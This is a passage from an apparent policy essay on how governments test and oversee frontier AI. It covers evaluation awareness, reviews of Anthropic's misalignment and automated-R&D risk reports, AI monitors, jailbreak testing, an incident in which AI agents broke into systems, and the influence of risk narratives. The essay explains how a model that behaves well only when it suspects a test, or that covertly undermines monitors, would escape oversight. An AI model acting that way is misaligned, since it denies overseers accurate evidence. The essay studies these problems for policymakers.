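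Critics of regulation use the same films. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, point out that the investor Marc Andreessen, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, associates people who worry about technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator. This tactic is effective because a sceptic can truthfully say that today's AI shows none of a film robot's malice, and the audience may forget that the argument that AI is dangerous never depended on malice. By the autumn of 2026, a minister could have explained the danger more briefly and accurately by describing what the agents did in July than by referring to a film.

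### Testing a model that suspects a test

Governments have relied on testing from the start. At Bletchley they wanted developers to ensure safety "through systems for safety testing, through evaluations", in the Call mandatory testing before deployment, and in Paris independent evaluation throughout a model's life. Evaluation awareness weakens all three kinds of testing, and none of the texts mentions it.

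AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can suspect a test without being sure, and even a model that is sure may not change what it does, so the figure doesn't show that the model was pretending to behave well 96% of the time. It also means little without knowing how often the same model suspects a test when it is doing real work.

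Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model breaks its instructions in 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.4% of them. If it suspects a test in 5% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 9.5% of those, about 24 times as often. If it suspected a test in 96% of real tasks too, the two rates would be equal and the evaluation would be accurate. A low rate of misbehaviour in a test can therefore reassure people far too much when the model is good at telling tests from real tasks.

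According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the most important claim in Anthropic's argument for the safety of its models is that they are unlikely to be good at covertly undermining the methods Anthropic uses to check them. If this is true, the fact that staff have not seen serious misalignment is evidence that there isn't any, but if it is false, much of the rest of the argument fails. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

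METR, the group that had tested o3, reviewed this argument in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low for the models it had as of July. METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or its success at alignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

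Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. A minister who heard only that an independent group agreed the risk was low would have missed the most important point. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, its successors may not be safe, and Mythos 5.2 was already one of those successors.

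### What a test can still show

Tests remain useful if officials are careful about what they conclude from them. A model that writes working attack software in a test can write attack software, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. Detecting a test might lead a model to hide an ability, but can't give it one it lacks, so a test shows the minimum a model can do. Misbehaviour in a test is also informative, and arguably more alarming if the model had detected that it might be watched.

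Tests of safeguards are also less affected by the problem, because they measure how much work an attacker has to do. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports how long the institute's testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way.

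In each of these cases, bad results are more reliable than good ones. A sensible rule would let a failed test block a release but would not treat a pass as enough to allow one. The leaders who signed the Call asked for mandatory testing but did not discuss what a pass would show. A politician who compares AI with aircraft will probably assume that a pass works like an aircraft's safety certificate.

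Evidence from ordinary use can help. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers gained some confidence from the public's existing use of the model. This is awkward for regulators, because some of the best evidence arrives after the decision to release a model. If only the company uses a model, there is no evidence from public use.

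Testers could also make their tests more realistic, and so harder for models to recognise, but realism can be dangerous. In the cyber test it reported in August, AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring runs live and reviewed its test design. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. The restrictions protect people outside the test, but they may also give a model another clue that it is being tested.

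This is partly why the institute emphasizes monitoring so heavily. The usual method, as Taylor and colleagues describe it, is to have another AI model read an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and block anything harmful before it takes effect. Unlike a test, a monitor can watch real work. But monitoring depends on properties that the institute found to be weakening, so governments would be unwise to trust monitors as much as they have trusted tests.

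### The problem that no text mentions

None of the four texts mentions recursive self-improvement, even though it was one of Dario Amodei's main reasons for wanting a slowdown. The leaders who signed the Call mentioned warnings about "the pace of development", but not that AI itself might be speeding up development. They had stronger reasons to discuss this possibility than most people realised.

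In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the company's claims about AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. No declaration would have required Anthropic to tell a government about this. The Call proposed that states meet when models cross capability thresholds, but this example shows how hard it may be to agree that a model has crossed one.

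METR had seen far more material for this work than for its October review, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential details from speeding up other developers' work. That is a respectable reason, since helping competitors move faster could make the danger worse, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

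METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. It could also publish its main conclusions freely. These terms are more precise than anything in the declarations. The leaders behind the Call wanted evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks" but did not ask that they be free to report what they found. The Paris signatories agreed to publish "non-sensitive findings", and METR's experience suggests how much a company might want to classify as sensitive. A public evaluator could at least show ministers the redacted evidence.

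### What officials added

The clearest gain is that governments now have their own testers, who can give politicians more information than the official texts contain. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU supported the growth of public institutes and cooperation between them. Britain's institute tests models before and after deployment and passes its findings to developers to help them strengthen their safeguards, according to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The government also funds alignment research through the institute. Both the 96% figure and the blunt statement that alignment is unsolved came from this institute.

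Incident reporting has also improved, at least in the official texts. The Bletchley Declaration did not include it. The Paris signatories wanted to share information about "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, which would include near misses. Their wording is cautious, though, and they only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of "exploring whether" a new mechanism would help. They were firmer about whistleblowers, since policymakers committed to give employees confidential channels for raising concerns without retaliation. This promise could be more useful, because an employee may know about a dangerous internal system months before anyone outside the company.

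Governments have made less progress on shared definitions than the wording of the Paris declaration suggests. It uses the term "loss of control", but its signatories defined neither that term nor "AI control incident". The July break-in counts as a loss of control under some official definitions but not others, so two governments could sign the same text and report different events.

Governments have made even less progress on limits. In Seoul, more than two dozen of them promised to agree on the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, which Computer Weekly reported under the headline *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. Stanciuc reports that the Paris declaration still contained no shared risk limits, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it was too weak. A promise to build a common framework is a small result for two and a half years, especially when so many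 companies had failed to set clear limits for themselves.

Officials paid more attention than most safety researchers to who has power over AI and who gets to use it. In the Call, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders wanted closer oversight, but without making access to AI's benefits more unequal between countries. In Paris, policymakers recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. A country such as Zambia would face that question if somebody else's system harmed it.

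Little of this was in the technical literature, judging by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. They narrowed more than 2,700 papers to 383 and sorted the risks these addressed into eight types. The most common type was noise and unusual data, which can make a model fail. All eight concern how a system behaves or how people check it, and none concerns who owns it or who can afford it. The least common type was "undesirable behaviour", which includes work on whether an AI system would accept correction. This part of the field has influenced world leaders the most.

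The limits of the search make this comparison less certain. It ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, and excluded most work that had not been peer reviewed, which is where much of the writing on loss of control appears. It also looked for words such as "safe" and "robust", so it would have missed research on surveillance, labour or monopoly. Other scholars had been writing about power for years, but officials put it in the same text as misalignment, which safety researchers had rarely done.

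### Do stories about risk steer governments?

Some scholars think the way people talk about AI risk strongly influences what governments do about it. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue this using the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of the future that a society builds into its institutions. They compare three texts, each representing one camp: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for those who fear extinction; Andreessen's manifesto, for those who want AI to develop as fast as possible; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), for those who concentrate on present injustice.

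For each text, they ask what future it describes, who wins and loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much choice people have. They conclude that all three pictures of the future present the course of AI as largely fixed, which narrows the choices governments consider. Fear of extinction leads to centralised control, enthusiasm leads to deregulation, and some critics come to see reform as futile.

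The claim that MIRI treats the future as fixed is hard to accept. In *The Problem*, MIRI asks for an international agreement to halt or strictly regulate AI and for an "off switch", and people who campaign for a halt presumably believe that one is possible. Oldenburg and Papyshev also have too little evidence for a claim about governments, because they read three manifestos and no government decisions. They do cite a more relevant study, in which Bareis and Katzenbach examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The study shows that the governments used similar language, but not that the language caused their decisions.

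The record from 2014 to 2026 supports a weaker version of the claim: stories about risk seem to have influenced what governments studied. Rishi Sunak compared AI with a pandemic and set up a taskforce modelled on the vaccine taskforce, which moved towards frontier risks within months. When the Trump administration preferred a story about a race, the American institute got a mandate to study "demonstrable" risks, which left little room for work on loss of control.

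Stories had much less influence on what governments restricted. Ursula von der Leyen read the extinction statement aloud and then recommended a law she had already proposed. JD Vance read a story in which a race with China ends in catastrophe, and still worried that a pause would let China win. Leaders mostly fitted the warnings to plans they already had. The largest change in official language came in the autumn of 2026, after real break-ins, which the Call for Control mentions before its requests. The older stories probably helped people interpret what had happened, but they had been available for a decade without leading to such a text.

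Oldenburg and Papyshev credit critics of AI's present harms with influencing the EU's AI Act, and they seem to be right. But the Act also repeats the Bletchley phrase about control and human intent, and its code of practice makes companies assess the risk of losing control of their models. At least in Brussels, attention to present harms did not displace concern about loss of control.
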